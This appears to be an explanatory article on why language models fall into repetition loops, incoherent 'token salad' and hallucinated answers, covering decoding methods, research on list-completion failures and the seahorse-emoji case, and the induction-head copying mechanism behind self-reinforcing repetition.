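# Why question-answering models fall into repeated tokens and nonsense, and what this shows about how they fail

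## How a model answers a question, and four ways the answer breaks down

A question-answering language model is a computer program that takes a question as text and returns an answer as text, as chatbots such as ChatGPT do. The answer usually reads well and is often right, but a well-written answer can also be false. Occasionally the model repeats one phrase until it reaches a length limit, or produces words that have no connection with one another. Researchers have described such breakdowns since at least 2018, using terms with overlapping meanings (degeneration, looping, gibberish, hallucination), and models released in 2026 still show them.

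### From question to answer

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution.

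The surrounding software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each token the model writes becomes input for all later ones, just as the user's words are. No step compares the new paragraph with the last one, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out, so a sentence that has just appeared twice is simply part of the text to continue.

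A mechanism called attention lets the model use all the earlier tokens when it computes the next one, giving more weight to some than to others. Certain attention components find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. This copying is useful because answers have to reuse names and quote passages.

An answer ends when the software picks a special end-of-text token, which is part of the model's vocabulary and gets a probability just as ordinary words do. If the software never picks it, the answer continues until it reaches a maximum length that the operator has set. Chat models have a similar token for the end of a turn. According to Raschka, if the software checks for the wrong token, the model finishes its reply, then writes the user's next message and continues both sides of the conversation.

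Entropy measures how spread out the next-token distribution is. It is calculated in bits as H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each token and the sum covers all tokens. If one token has all the probability, the entropy is zero. Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits, and 100,000 give about 16.6. Entropy describes only the next token, so it doesn't directly measure whether an answer is true. For example, it can be close to zero halfway through a false name, because the next token is almost certain.

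### Choosing one token

Suppose a small, badly trained model has just written "The capital is Canberra." and only four tokens could come next. "The", which would start the same sentence over, has a probability of 0.50. The end-of-text token has 0.30. "It", which might lead to a further fact, has 0.15, and "lunch", which doesn't fit, has 0.05. These numbers are made up, but real systems do the same arithmetic.

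Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "The". Temperature sampling divides every score by the temperature, then draws a token at random from the resulting distribution. The division is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling, which favours the most probable token, while a temperature of 2 takes their square roots, which makes improbable tokens more likely. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

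Top-p sampling excludes the least likely tokens. With p = 0.9, the software adds up the token probabilities, starting with the highest, until the total reaches at least 0.9 (0.50, then 0.80, then 0.95). It keeps those three tokens, drops "lunch", and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.95 so that they sum to 1.

| Next token | Raw distribution | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-p 0.9 |
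|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.50 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| end of text | 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| "It" | 0.15 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| "lunch" | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.65 | 0 | 1.17 | 1.89 | 1.43 |

Greedy decoding is certain to restart the sentence. If "The" is still the most likely token after the second copy (and each repetition tends to raise a phrase's probability further), it will restart the sentence again and never choose the end-of-text token. Flattening the distribution makes unsuitable tokens more likely. A temperature of 2 more than doubles the share of "lunch", and even at the original 5 per cent per token, a hundred-token answer would contain at least one such token more than 99 per cent of the time.

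Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, got both repetition and nonsense from one model and one prompt. They gave GPT-2 Large the opening of a news story about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, which is related to greedy decoding but looks for the most probable continuation as a whole, repeated the name "Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México" over and over. Sampling from the raw distribution produced cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and the remark "Lunch, marge." They proposed top-p sampling as a remedy, and it is still in general use. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, report that developers recommend a temperature of 0.6 for two families of open models, with top-p 0.95 for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama.

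### Models that do not write their answers

All of this applies to generative models, which compose an answer token by token. Other question-answering systems are more limited. A span-selecting model takes a question and a passage, scores each position in the passage as a possible start or end of the answer, and returns the words from the chosen start to the chosen end. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, such as yes and no or the letters A to D on a multiple-choice test.

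Neither kind feeds its output back in as input, so neither can get stuck repeating its own output, and a classifier can't produce a string of unrelated words. When such a model fails on a question that makes no sense, the failure looks like an ordinary answer, because some label always has the highest score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that producing a valid answer is in a sense harder than judging whether a given answer is valid, because producing one requires implicitly judging every candidate.

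### Four failures

**Hallucination** is fluent output that is false or has no basis in the input. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all of them wrong, because his birthday is in autumn. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses the word more broadly, for anything "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". That includes gibberish, as well as true statements that the source doesn't contain. The narrower sense is more useful here because fluent falsehoods and gibberish may well have different causes, and using one word for both would hide that.

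A **tight loop** is the same token sequence repeated exactly. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) gives a formal condition. If w(t) is the token at position t, the output is in a cycle of length n when w(t) = w(t+n) for every t from some point T on, whatever came before T. For "no no no no", n is 1, and for a looping sentence of twelve tokens, n is 12.

The formula assumes an endless text, but real outputs stop. If "every t" covers only positions up to the last token, then any text whose last token also appeared earlier satisfies the formula, given a large enough n. Researchers therefore also require a minimum number of copies, though they disagree on how many.

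The terms tight loop and soft loop come from *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a study of Google's Gemma 4 models. In a **soft loop**, the form of the output advances while its content stays the same. When asked for the 88 constellations, the E2B version of Gemma 4 gave 47 mostly correct entries, then "Volans" for entries 48 to 88. Because "48. Volans" and "49. Volans" are different token sequences, the list meets the condition for a tight loop only if the numbers are removed.

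Stripping list numbers does not catch every soft loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model working on a competition problem about pairing letters into two-letter words. The model kept re-deriving the fact that each word is a sorted pair, and only later began repeating one statement verbatim. The first stage is also a soft loop, but someone has to judge that the content has stopped advancing, so the definition of a soft loop is less exact than that of a tight one.

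**Token salad** is output whose tokens do not form coherent sentences. Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026), in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, quote a speech model that produced "core offensive of the core the good blue of the event seven" after 13 minutes of talk. Token salad can also be much briefer. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a few seemingly random tokens, in one case a single Tibetan token, that interrupt a chain of thought, after which the text mostly continues as if they were not there. Some researchers use "word salad" to mean useless repetition, which is nearly the opposite of token salad.

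The four breakdowns differ in whether the text is coherent and whether it still adds anything new. Text is coherent if its sentences parse and belong together, and it adds something new if it includes anything a reader could not have filled in from what came before.

A hallucination and a correct answer are both coherent and new, so nobody can tell them apart without knowing the facts. A loop is usually coherent piece by piece but adds nothing new. A reader who has seen five entries of "Volans" can write out the rest of the list, and in a tight loop doesn't even have to count. Token salad is incoherent, but it is new in the thin sense that the next word is always a surprise. Nonsense can also repeat, and when it does, it meets the condition w(t) = w(t+n) and counts as a tight loop.

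### Hard cases

A song's refrain repeats word for word, but the song is not a loop, because a new verse separates each refrain from the next and no choice of T and n fits the rest of the song. A song that ends with one line sung twelve times is a harder case, because its ending fits the formula even though nobody would call the song broken.

The same difficulty comes up when a user asks a model to write one letter a hundred times. A perfect response meets the condition for a tight loop. The formula describes the text, then, and the text counts as a failure only if the request did not call for it. At the 101st letter the response turns from obedience into a loop, although nothing about the letters has changed. (The count may well go wrong. The model works on tokens, and a single token may hold several letters, which is also why models used to miscount the r's in "strawberry".)

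Chen and Wang tested the effect of ignoring this distinction. They gave two models twelve tasks that require repetition, such as copying a sentence eight times or putting a chorus after each of four verses. With the recommended settings, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts and Qwen3-4B in 91 per cent. When they switched on DRY, a widely used sampling rule that penalises a token for extending a sequence already in the text, success fell to 10 and 12 per cent respectively. DRY acts only on the tokens, so it penalises repetition even when the user has asked for it.

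The number of repetitions that counts as a loop is a matter of convention. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) includes worked examples for sorting transcripts. In one, a speaker goes to the store and "I I I just couldn't remember" what to buy, which the paper classifies as human hesitation. In another, a summary of Cinderella repeats the same sentence about her poverty and her cruel father about twelve times, which the paper classifies as a loop. The cutoff has to fall somewhere between three and twelve repetitions.

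Conversely, a model can hallucinate without looping. It might produce a coherent list of a hundred different names, all invented, and a program that looks for repetition would not flag it. Lazaridis and colleagues caution that, even when their detector finds no loop, an output may still be incomplete or wrong.

A false answer repeated twenty times is both a hallucination and a loop. Text is hallucinated if it doesn't match the world (or a passage the user supplied), and it loops if it keeps repeating itself, so the two can occur together or apart. For example, "The capital is Canberra" repeated twenty times is a loop, but it is true. The constellation list is partly right. Volans is a real constellation, so one of its 41 appearances may count as correct, but the others are false as entries in a list of 88 different constellations.

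The labels apply to stretches of output, so a single answer can have several. The speech model that Kim and colleagues quote began with a coherent greeting, was repeating "you go back to your normal life" at six minutes, fell silent at around nine, and was producing word salad at thirteen.

### What a repeated answer might reveal

These definitions don't explain why a model repeats itself, but there are several possible explanations. The model may lack the fact it needs to continue the answer, and repeat itself instead. Attention may copy earlier tokens in a way that makes further copying more likely, regardless of what the model has learned. The sampling rule may cause the repetition by always taking the top token or by discarding every alternative. Or the input may be so unlike the training data that the next-token distribution is no longer any guide to what should come next.

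These four causes are hard to tell apart from the output, since any of them could produce the same repeated line. Mahaut and Franzon note an apparent paradox in that repetition can follow from uncertainty, when the model lacks what it needs to pick the right token, and also from overconfidence, when it gives far too much probability to the next token of a cycle. But the explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes one condition and leaves the others alone. If missing knowledge is the cause, models should loop more on questions whose answers they lack. If copying is the cause, extra copies of an arbitrary phrase should make that phrase more likely even when no fact is involved. If the sampling rule is the cause, changing it should end the loop with the same model and the same question. If an odd input is the cause, replacing it with an ordinary one should end the loop.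 More than one cause may apply at once, since a loop may start for one reason and continue for another.

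## Do models repeat themselves when they run out of knowledge?

Missing knowledge is an attractive explanation for repetition because it would also explain hallucination. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) treat exact repetition, loosely repetitive text and hallucination as fallbacks that a model produces when it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly. In their view, repeating a phrase is the simplest fallback, because a phrase already in the answer fits the context. A convincing false name is harder to produce because it must be both new and of the right kind.

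According to this account, models fail when their knowledge runs out, a single answer goes from correct items to invented ones to repeats, and stronger models invent items where weaker models repeat themselves. A stronger model here is one that has more parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), has seen more training text, or has had extra training in following instructions.

### Asking for more answers than exist

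The main experiment uses 95 questions with short lists of answers, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. Each prompt calls for 25 items and starts the list, as in "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings" followed by a new line with "1." No question has more than 15 correct answers, so at least ten of the 25 entries must be wrong, repeated or missing. Ivgi and colleagues mostly used greedy decoding, which keeps sampling randomness out of the results.

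Each entry was scored as correct, invented or repeated. An item can count as correct or invented only the first time it appears. After that it is a repeat, even if it is true. Asked for 25 planets in the solar system, one model listed the eight planets, then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, and then kept returning to the last four until it reached entry 25. That makes 8 correct entries, 5 inventions and 12 repeats. "Invention" is a little harsh here, because all five are real bodies and astronomers in the early nineteenth century counted all but Pluto as planets. After entry 25 the model wrote out the prompt again and started over from Mercury.

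Of the three further sets of questions, one has 100 list questions with answers from Wikipedia. Another has the same questions with made-up names as their subjects, so that no correct answer exists. For example, a model might have to list 25 manga by the invented artist Haru Tanemura. The last set consists of requests for biographies of 125 people, 25 from each of five levels of fame.

The models came from four open model families, all released by 2024: Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Pythia is the most useful for comparisons because its eight sizes share the same training data and its developers published 154 snapshots of each model taken during training. Ivgi and colleagues left out the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 because its output was so poor that they suspected a faulty upload.

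### More inventions, fewer repeats

On the 95 list questions, larger Pythia models gave more correct answers, more invented ones and fewer repeats, and the OLMo and Llama 2 families showed the same trend. On questions about made-up subjects, invented answers rose from about 15 per cent in Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30 per cent in larger ones, while the share of repeats fell. None of these models declined to answer.

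Longer training had a similar effect. Pythia-6.9B mostly repeated itself after 2 to 4 billion tokens of training text, then gave more correct answers and more invented ones as training went on. Instruction-trained models also repeated less and invented more than the versions without that training. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was an exception, often ending its list early or changing the subject.

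For the biographies, a program split each text into individual claims, and ChatGPT 3.5 checked them against Wikipedia. Larger Pythia models made more claims about very obscure people, and a larger share of those claims were false. This result is less certain than the others because the checking method's developers had found that larger models within a family were generally more accurate. Ivgi and colleagues acknowledge the conflict.

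They also took five samples per question from Pythia-12B at each of several temperatures. As the temperature rose, the model repeated itself less but made up more answers, and it got fewer questions right. If a correct token has a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding always picks it, but sampling at a temperature of 1 misses it almost half the time. Raising p in top-p sampling produced the same pattern. A setting that reduces repetition can therefore give the user more false answers, which are much harder to spot than loops.

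Part of this trade-off between repetition and invention is arithmetic, though. Suppose a model has listed every true answer it can find and still has 15 lines to fill. Unless it ends the list, it can only repeat answers or invent new ones, so any change that reduces repetition will increase invention, whatever goes on inside the model. It is more informative that the models so rarely ended the list.

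### Does the demand for 25 items force the failure?

The prompt about the Olympic rings wrongly gives the number of colours as 25, when there are five. Even a model that knew everything about the rings would have twenty lines left to fill after listing them, so the experiment can't separate running out of knowledge from running out of true answers.

Ivgi and colleagues reran the 95 questions without the number, so the prompt read "The following colors are in the Olympic rings:". Larger Pythia models still repeated less than smaller ones (9.7 repeats per answer, compared with 16.4) and invented more (6.2 inventions, compared with 2.9). The increase in inventions was only about half the drop in repeats.

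This is a fair reply to the objection, but the model is still under some pressure to keep generating text. Pythia's developers trained it on fixed-length sequences, and base models of this kind (those without instruction training) generally don't produce an end-of-text token. At best, such a model can leave the list and start on something else.

The researchers also showed the base models how to end a list and move on. They put three short, complete lists before each question (the moons of Mars, the species in *The Lion King* and the vegetables in a Greek salad), each followed directly by a new topic. Pythia and OLMo still invented more than seven entries per answer on average. Llama 2 and especially Llama 3 picked up the pattern and often moved on to a new topic instead of filling the list. In almost all cases, Pythia-410M wrote a list of five items and then repeated the whole list indefinitely,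 which made it seem to have learned the pattern too until the researchers read its output.

When asked in the prompt to list only facts they were sure of and then stop, nearly all the instruction-tuned models invented more than they did without that request.

The Llama results limit the claim that failures appear when knowledge runs out. A model that has run out of correct answers can stop or change the subject, if it has learned to. It repeats itself or invents answers only if it keeps answering, which depends on its training and the prompt.

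The claim is also hard to test. Ivgi and colleagues say that a model's uncertainty might not show in its next-token distribution, because once a fallback is under way, its tokens may get very high probabilities. This makes the account compatible with loops that begin with high confidence. But if confident and hesitant repeats both count as signs of uncertainty, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the account. Tests that vary what the model knows, such as those using made-up subjects and obscure biographies, are better.

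### What the order of an answer shows

For each model, Ivgi and colleagues drew a chart with one row per question and one coloured cell per entry. In the chart for Pythia-12B, almost every row starts with correct answers, continues with invented ones and ends in repeats. Some lists don't follow this pattern. One list of halogens opened with caesium and neon, which are not halogens, and didn't reach chlorine until eighth place, after sulphur and phosphorus. A list of the phases of sleep had no invented entries. It named five phases, then kept repeating the same five up to entry 25.

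To test the order statistically, the researchers numbered the labels (1 for a repeat, 2 for an invention and 3 for a correct answer) and defined a ShiftScore. If f(i) is the label of entry i in a list of n entries, then

ShiftScore = (number of positions i where f(i+1) ≥ f(i)) / (n − 1).

The inequality looks reversed. The account predicts that labels fall from 3 to 2 to 1, but this formula gives higher scores to labels that rise or stay level. It may just be a misprint for ≤. The direction makes a large difference to the score for the planet list, which has 8 correct entries, 5 invented ones and 12 repeats.

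| Order of the 25 labels | Score as printed (≥) | Score with the inequality reversed (≤) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, invented, repeated | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Repeated, invented, correct | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Random order, on average | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The predicted order and its opposite both score far above a random order. Of the 24 neighbouring pairs in the list, 22 have equal labels, and these pairs count under either version of the formula. The score therefore mainly measures whether the labels come in blocks.

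Ivgi and colleagues compared each answer's score with the average over 1,000 random reorderings, and the difference was significant (p below 10⁻⁸) for all 14 models on every set of lists they tested. They add that the test's U-statistic was always positive, but U counts pairs and so can't be negative. The test therefore shows that the order is not random, while the evidence for its direction is in the coloured charts.

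Correcting the formula would still leave another problem. The first entry of a list can't be a repeat, and later entries have more earlier ones to match. If you draw names from a hat that holds ten, putting each one back, the tenth draw repeats an earlier name 61 per cent of the time and the twenty-fifth 92 per cent of the time. Repeats therefore become more common towards the end even though random draws involve no knowledge or fallbacks. Shuffling the labels of a finished answer doesn't correct for this, because it allows impossible orders in which a repeat comes before the item it repeats. A fairer baseline would shuffle the items and then label them again.

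The rest of the order, with correct answers before invented ones, is not built in, but it has a fairly ordinary explanation. Greedy decoding writes the most probable names first, and on easy questions those are mostly the true ones. The unbroken runs of repeats are also longer than drawing names from the hat would produce, since even the twenty-fifth draw is a new name 8 per cent of the time. Something does seem to keep a model repeating once it has begun.

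The order is less strict in connected prose, where true and false statements can alternate before repetition begins. In a biography of the actress Elsa Pataky, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 gives true film credits, then false ones, then true facts about her marriage and birth, then false details about her parents. After that it rewords earlier statements, and finally it repeats them word for word. The labels are unreliable here too, because the scoring counts some reworded facts as correct a second time instead of as repeats.

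### Gemma 4 and the lists it could not finish

The models in these experiments are old, but Google's stronger Gemma 4 models, from 2026, still fall into loops. Lazaridis and colleagues gave four of them eight requests for lists: the 88 constellations, the 151 original Pokémon, the episodes of *Firefly*, the episodes of *The Wire*, the Marvel films from 2008 to 2023, the US presidents, the member states of the EU and the noble gases. Each model answered each request eight times with thinking mode off and eight times with it on. In thinking mode, the model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with top-p 0.95 and cut off every output at 1,536 tokens.

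| Gemma 4 model | Loops with thinking off (of 64) | Loops with thinking on (of 64) | Tight loops | Soft loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B (smallest) | 7 | 6 | 0 | 13 |
| E4B | 8 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 26B | 4 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| 31B (largest) | 1 | 13 | 8 | 6 |

Of the 512 outputs, 51 contained a loop, and all of these came from three of the eight requests: the constellations (20), *Firefly* (18) and *The Wire* (13). With thinking off, E2B looped on the constellations in 7 of 8 runs, and E4B did the same on *Firefly*. In a second round, with new random seeds and reworded versions of four of the requests, 46 of 256 outputs looped. Two new requests, for the 50 US states and the 118 chemical elements, produced no loops in 128 outputs.

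This pattern favours the knowledge account. *Firefly* has only 14 episodes, yet E4B looped on them in 11 of 16 runs. The list of 151 Pokémon produced no loops in the first round, and neither did the list of 118 elements in the second, so length is not the main factor. Lazaridis and colleagues describe the models as uncertain about *Firefly* and report that the models often invent a title or repeat a real one, "The Message".

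The evidence is weaker for the claim that stronger models invent where weaker ones repeat. The largest Gemma model looped about as often as the smallest. The two smaller models' loops were almost all soft, and most of the tight loops came from the two larger models, even though exact repetition is supposed to be the simplest fallback. However, five of the 31B model's soft loops were on the constellations and may be false alarms. In longer runs, the same detector flagged that model for checking off letters that begin no constellation ("W: (none), X: (none)"), and the model then gave a complete list. The study also didn't count inventions, so it can't show whether they increase with size. It does show that size alone hasn't removed repetition in this family.

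Turning thinking mode on or off provides a cleaner comparison, because it changes how the model produces an answer but not its parameters, and so not what it has learned. When asked for the episodes of *The Wire*, the 31B model looped in none of 8 runs with thinking off and in 5 of 8 with thinking on. Missing knowledge therefore can't have been enough to cause those loops, though it may have been necessary.

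In the E2B constellation list, every entry from 48 to 88 is "Volans". The wording of the request suggests that the model reached the end of the alphabet too early, rather than that it knew only 47 constellations. The model was asked for the 88 names in alphabetical order, which ends with Virgo, Volans and Vulpecula. It had reached Virgo by entry 47, so it must have skipped about forty names, and it had 41 lines to fill with only two names left. It may well have known some of the skipped names, but it couldn't go back for them without breaking the order. A model that has to find 25 colours in the Olympic rings is in a similar position.

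Reaching the end of the alphabet can't explain every case, however. In another looping run, the model repeated Scorpius, which has fifteen constellations after it alphabetically. Asking about the missing constellations separately (which constellation represents a queen on a throne, for example) would help distinguish names the model never learned from names it couldn't retrieve at that point in the list. Neither Lazaridis and colleagues nor Ivgi and colleagues report such a test.

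The failures took another form when Lazaridis and colleagues allowed longer outputs. They gave the models the three troublesome requests again, with thinking on and limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The 26B model failed to finish in 34 of 48 runs, and the 31B model in 32. Many of these runs ended in exact loops, but in 17 of the 26B runs and 6 of the 31B runs the model was still correcting itself in varied wording when it reached the limit. The researchers use the term "doom looping" for the broader pattern, in which a model goes over the same uncertain fact without settling it. In one example, the 31B model kept proposing "The Detail" as the sixth episode of *The Wire*, wrote "no", then "I am looping", and started again. "The Detail" is the second episode. Other outputs included "I must be hallucinating" and "Let me start over".

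The two smaller models finished in at least 46 of 48 runs. Their answers could still be wrong, since a list that ends in forty-one copies of Volans also counts as finished.

Lazaridis and colleagues consider the self-correction consistent with a gap in factual knowledge, but say their experiments do not establish the cause. When they edited the weights of the two larger models to suppress loops, exact repetition became rarer but endless self-correction became more common. This supports their explanation, since discouraging repetition would not supply a title the models lacked.

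### The seahorse emoji

A model can fail this way even when it isn't asked for a long list. In 2025 people noticed that chatbots broke down when asked whether there was a seahorse emoji. There was no such emoji, and the organisation that maintains the Unicode standard, which defines the set of emoji, had rejected a proposal for one in 2018. *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025), a post by the researcher Theia Vogel on vgel.me, analyses the failure. It opens by putting the question to GPT-5 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all three go wrong.

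The failure has two parts, a false belief that a seahorse emoji exists and then an inability to produce it. duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two possible explanations from Vogel for the false belief. Models may have learned it from the many people who wrongly remember a seahorse emoji, or they may have generalised from the many other sea creatures that do have one, which would be a reasonable guess for a person too.

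To study the second part, Vogel used the logit lens. A model computes each token in a series of layers. The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to each layer's output, which shows what token the model would have produced if it had stopped there.

*Is there a seahorse emoji?* reproduces an explanation of the last step that it attributes to Brian Huang. To write "hello", a model has to build an internal vector (a long list of numbers) that resembles the one for the token "hello". The last layer then scores every token in the vocabulary by how well its vector matches the one the model built. For a seahorse emoji, the model builds a vector that amounts to "seahorse" plus "emoji". This approach would work for most animals, but no token fits a seahorse emoji. Some token still has to score highest, so the model outputs a related emoji, such as a fish.

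The wrong emoji is now part of the text. The model often then writes that this is not a seahorse and tries again. The text still needs a seahorse emoji, so the vector and its closest match are much the same as before.

seahorse-bench, a website that collects models' answers to this question, has an example from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. In its chain of thought the model proposes a dolphin, notes that it is a dolphin, and proposes the dolphin again, several times over. A second run on seahorse-bench goes the same way. Another response on the site has no such doubts. It describes how the seahorse looks on Apple, Android and Windows devices, and supplies the code U+1F99B, which belongs to the hippopotamus. One question can thus produce a loop in one answer and an elaborate invention in another.

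Futurism reported on ChatGPT's answers and took them as a sign that chatbots make up facts to satisfy the user. That might explain why a model says yes, but not why it keeps making corrections, because those don't satisfy the user.

The case fits the fallback account only in part. The model lacks a token for what it is trying to write, but it doesn't lack an answer, because "no" would have been correct and easy to produce. It also shows little sign of uncertainty, since it begins with a confident yes. The loop starts from a false belief, and correcting that belief would prevent it.

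The repeats also differ from those Ivgi and colleagues describe. They argue that a model falls back on an earlier phrase because that phrase is known to be plausible in the context. In the seahorse transcripts, and in the 31B model's attempts at *The Wire*, the model has just rejected the item it repeats. It identifies the item as wrong but can't produce the right one, which recalls the argument of Kalai and colleagues that producing a valid answer is harder than judging one. Missing knowledge explains why the model finds no better candidate, but not why a dolphin it has already rejected remains its most likely next output.

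## Why one repetition makes the next more likely

A model can repeat an answer it has rejected, such as "dolphin", because the word is already in the text. Language models assign a higher probability to a phrase that has already appeared, and each repetition usually raises that probability further. Researchers call this self-reinforcement. It doesn't require a gap in the model's knowledge, and it occurs even with strings of random tokens.

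Holtzman and colleagues described a positive feedback loop in GPT-2 Large, in which each repetition of a phrase makes the next more likely. They found it for the vast majority of phrases they tried, regardless of length or whether the phrases came from human writing or random sampling.

### Measuring self-reinforcement

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". Both texts end in the same two words, so any difference comes from the earlier sentence. They then repeated 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random tokens up to 100 times each, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. Their model had 750 million parameters, about as many as GPT-2 Large.

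In all three sets, a single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90 per cent of tokens. The average probability kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. Xu and colleagues also counted the tokens that had both gained probability and become the model's top choice. This count, the one that matters for greedy decoding, also rose with repetition.

When repeated, sentences to which the model initially assigned a high probability became more likely faster, and reached higher probabilities, than random sentences. Greedy decoding produces such high-probability sentences, so a model's own output is prone to looping.

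A toy example shows how quickly the effect can build up. A token with probability p has log-odds of ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when p is 0.5. Suppose the token that would continue a loop starts with log-odds of −1 and gains 1.5 with each repetition.

| Repetitions so far | Log-odds | Probability of continuing the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.97 |

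At a probability of 0.27, the token may or may not be the most likely one. After one repetition its probability is 0.62, and greedy decoding always picks a token with more than half the probability. Sampling can still pick a different token, but the chance of three repetitions in a row is 0.27 × 0.62 × 0.88, or about 15 per cent, compared with 2 per cent if the probability had stayed at 0.27. These numbers are made up, and the constant gain is a simplification, since the measured probabilities level off.

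Later models show the effect at least as strongly. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten copies brought the probability close to 1 even for sentences of random tokens. Xu and colleagues had found weaker reinforcement for random tokens, possibly because their training data came only from Wikipedia.

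*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* reports a similar test on two speech models. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up in the conversation, and counted how often the model said it in the next 20 seconds. More insertions led to more repeats in both models. When one of the models, PersonaPlex, fell into a loop spontaneously, the word it ended up repeating was already becoming more frequent before the loop began.

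These experiments support copying as a cause of repetition, because extra copies of an arbitrary phrase made the model more likely to repeat it even when there was no fact to recall. A missing answer probably doesn't explain why a model would repeat "purple".

Self-reinforcement is odd in a system that learns from human writing, because people rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. In the Wikipedia text that Xu and colleagues used, only about 0.02 per cent of sentences were consecutive repeats. A good predictor of such text should treat a repeated sentence as a fluke. Models don't, probably because copying so often gives the right prediction elsewhere.

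### How an induction head copies

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. For each position in the text, the network keeps a vector that each layer adds to. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions to the current one. A head computes a query for the current position and a key for each position it can attend to, then gives the most weight to the positions whose keys best match the query.

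An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. It depends on a simpler head in an earlier layer. The two heads process the text "I love oranges. I love" as follows.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds that token's identity to the vector. The vector at "oranges" now also contains the information that "love" came before.
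2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query at the final "love". The query matches keys at positions that follow a "love", which here means "oranges".
3. The head attends to "oranges" and copies its identity towards the output, which raises the score of "oranges" as the next token.
4. The software picks "oranges" and appends it. At the next step the same heads find what followed "oranges" before, a full stop, and the copying continues.

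*What Survives the Reset* (2026) traces these steps on the string "a b c a b" and points out that no part of the circuit depends on what the tokens mean. That is why random tokens reinforce themselves too. The circuit needs heads in two layers, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) note in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that one-layer models have no induction heads.

An attention head's weights must add up to one, so matching positions get a larger combined share when there are more of them relative to the rest of the text. This may be why more copies have more effect. Suppose a match gets 20 times the weight of an ordinary position, the looping sentence has ten tokens, and 100 unrelated tokens come before it. With one copy in the text, the head gives the right token 16 per cent of its attention (20 parts out of 129). Five copies raise the share to 41 per cent and fifty to 65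 per cent. It can never pass 69 per cent, because each new copy also adds nine tokens that don't match. These figures are invented and a real model has many heads, but Xu and colleagues measured the same pattern of a rise followed by a ceiling.

In a loop, copying also supports a single next token, because the same token has followed every earlier occurrence of the current one. In ordinary prose, different words have usually followed the earlier occurrences of a word, so copying gives some support to each of them.

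Copying is useful in ordinary text because so much of the text repeats. A surname that appears once in a news story will probably appear again, and a program uses the same variable names throughout. Olsson and colleagues give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where an induction head makes "sat on the mat" a more likely continuation. They also found that induction heads appear abruptly during training, at the same time as models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

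Researchers call this ability in-context learning, which includes picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) tested the connection between this ability and induction heads in Llama-3-8B by blocking only the matching step in 1 per cent of those heads. Performance on pattern tasks fell about as much as when the researchers disabled the same heads completely.

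The evidence for this mechanism is strongest in small models. Olsson and colleagues describe their evidence as causal for small models and correlational for large ones. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but still retrieves tokens by matching repeated sequences.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a test on three models with about a billion active parameters each. Removing eight or nine previous-token heads cut the share of correct predictions on an artificial copying test from 4.05 per cent to zero in Pythia 1B, and from 1 per cent to zero in OLMo 1B. Removing random heads did not lower the score in either model. In OLMoE, the score fell from 4.8 to 0.3 per cent, but removing random heads also lowered it to 1.3 per cent. All three models scored low before any heads were removed, so the test had little room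 to show a difference.

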